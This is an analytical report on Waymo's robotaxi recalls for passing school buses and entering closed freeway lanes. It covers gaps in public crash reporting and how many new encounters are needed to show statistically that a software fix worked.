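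Waymo says its field monitoring identified an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued, though it recognised only later that this was the first known case of the problem. NHTSA, however, learned of the problem from a media report about a robotaxi in Atlanta, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* also dates the Atlanta incident to 22 September, so it may be the same event. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The agency judged from this mileage and its contact with the company that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

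Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had a longer list, with 19 violations recorded by cameras on its buses. Its lawyer complained that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which offered reassurance about software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Austin officials also pointed to at least three incidents after that date. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal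 school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January.

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, on 12 January. A robotaxi in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the robotaxi did no worse than the traffic around it. An operator that used the worker's answer as a label would have recorded the encounter as handled correctly. The bus's cameras provided independent evidence that the answer was wrong.

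On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, and that the agency will investigate their causes.

Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If NHTSA's count runs until the query opened, roughly 36 school weeks followed. At an unchanged weekly rate, 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If the fix had cut the rate by 70%, slightly more than half would still have come after it. An outsider would need the number of incidents and the number of buses the cars met to tell these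 cases apart, but NHTSA marked the total incident count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it. Even a large improvement would not explain why so many incidents followed a fix that the company had called sufficient.

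### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures led to two rounds of fixes before a regulator intervened. According to a version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo submitted on 2 July 2026, one robotaxi in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing all six events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' ability to detect closures.

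On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

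The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo off the state's freeways on 11 November. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV cited three cars entering an active construction zone near Burlingame despite the earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and a car trying to pass police vehicles that were attempting to block a freeway. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

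On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is keeping its vehicles off freeways while it works on a fix. The second concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision in which a robotaxi had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

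| Recall | Vehicles | Known events before it | Remedy | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software, 5–17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents NHTSA has counted |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries into construction zones | Software, 16–29 June 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents by 9 November |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 closed-lane incidents | No freeway driving until a fix is ready | Too early to tell |
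| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | A collision | Software, completed 6 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed-lane incidents, and that its cars outperform comparable human drivers. The DMV was concerned about the danger to people working in the closed lanes, and a good overall crash rate doesn't show whether those workers are safe.

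The freeway filing doesn't explain how Waymo learned of the spring incidents. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars described the ride to the press (The Washington Times, 2026). Officers were present at the police blockade, and another driver filmed it, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo may have found every case in its own logs as well. In the spring, it restricted freeway driving within a day or so of each cluster. In the autumn, there were eight incidents over five weeks, but Waymo made a general halt only after the DMV's order. A published indicator with a limit of, say, two closed-lane entries would have shown whether Waymo was following its own rule.

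### What the public record leaves out

American companies have to report crashes involving automated vehicles under an NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

These reports usefully include the software generation, the severity of any injury and whether the car was within its operational design domain, but they have gaps. In one report from Austin, reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, "[XXX]" replaces the day and street names, so an outsider can't easily match the crash to a police record, a weather report or a road closure.

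A crash database misses dangerous failures that don't end in a crash, which is the more serious gap for this kind of monitoring. It would include neither the school-bus passes behind the December recall nor the closed-lane incidents. The public learned of them through recall filings, news reports, a school district and a state regulator. A district without cameras on its buses might have had nothing to report.

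Companies can also miss their own failures, as Tesla's data-labelling limits showed. An operator that searches harder will find more failures and look worse than one that doesn't. Recall filings don't correct for this, because they give the number of vehicles and known events but not the number of chances to fail. Thirteen construction-zone entries could be a high or low rate, depending on how many closures the cars passed. Regulators could ask companies to report the number of encounters together with the number of failures and the share of failures that somebody outside the company found first.

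### Showing that a fix worked

An operator should first list every known failure and find the cause of each, because a fix that stops the software from driving on doesn't help when a remote worker tells the car to go, as happened in Austin in January. The operator should then replay the recorded failures with the new software in a closed-loop simulation. It also needs to replay ordinary trips, since an update can introduce a new fault, as Waymo's August release did.

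Passing these replays shows that the software handles cases the engineers already know. The rest of the evidence has to come from new encounters that nobody used to develop the fix. If those encounters are independent, the rule of three and its extension to one or two failures give roughly the numbers below.

| Target failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | 630 |
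| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

Suppose the old software passed one active school bus in 100. The operator needs about 300 new encounters without a pass to show that the new software is better at all, about 3,000 to show that it is ten times better, and about 30,000 to show that it is 100 times better. If the fleet meets 300 such buses each school day, 3,000 encounters take two school weeks and 30,000 take more than half a school year, with no encounters added during the summer break.

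The operator should choose the target before it starts counting, and restart the count after any relevant software change. It should count every pass, whatever the cause, and check rare situations separately. For example, if a remote worker takes part in 5% of encounters, only 150 of 3,000 encounters will involve one. If none of those 150 goes wrong, the operator can conclude only that such encounters go wrong less than 2% of the time.

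Encounters must also be independent. The three cars near Burlingame entered the same construction zone, and correctly avoiding 300 different closures is much stronger evidence than avoiding the same one 300 times. For freeway work, it is therefore safest to count closures. The list of closures should come from the road authority, because a car that fails to recognise a closed lane won't log it.

Collecting this evidence with driverless cars would put road workers at risk if the fix didn't work. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car who can take over. Whenever the specialist has to steer the car away from a closed lane, the operator should count that as a failure, even though the car never entered the lane.
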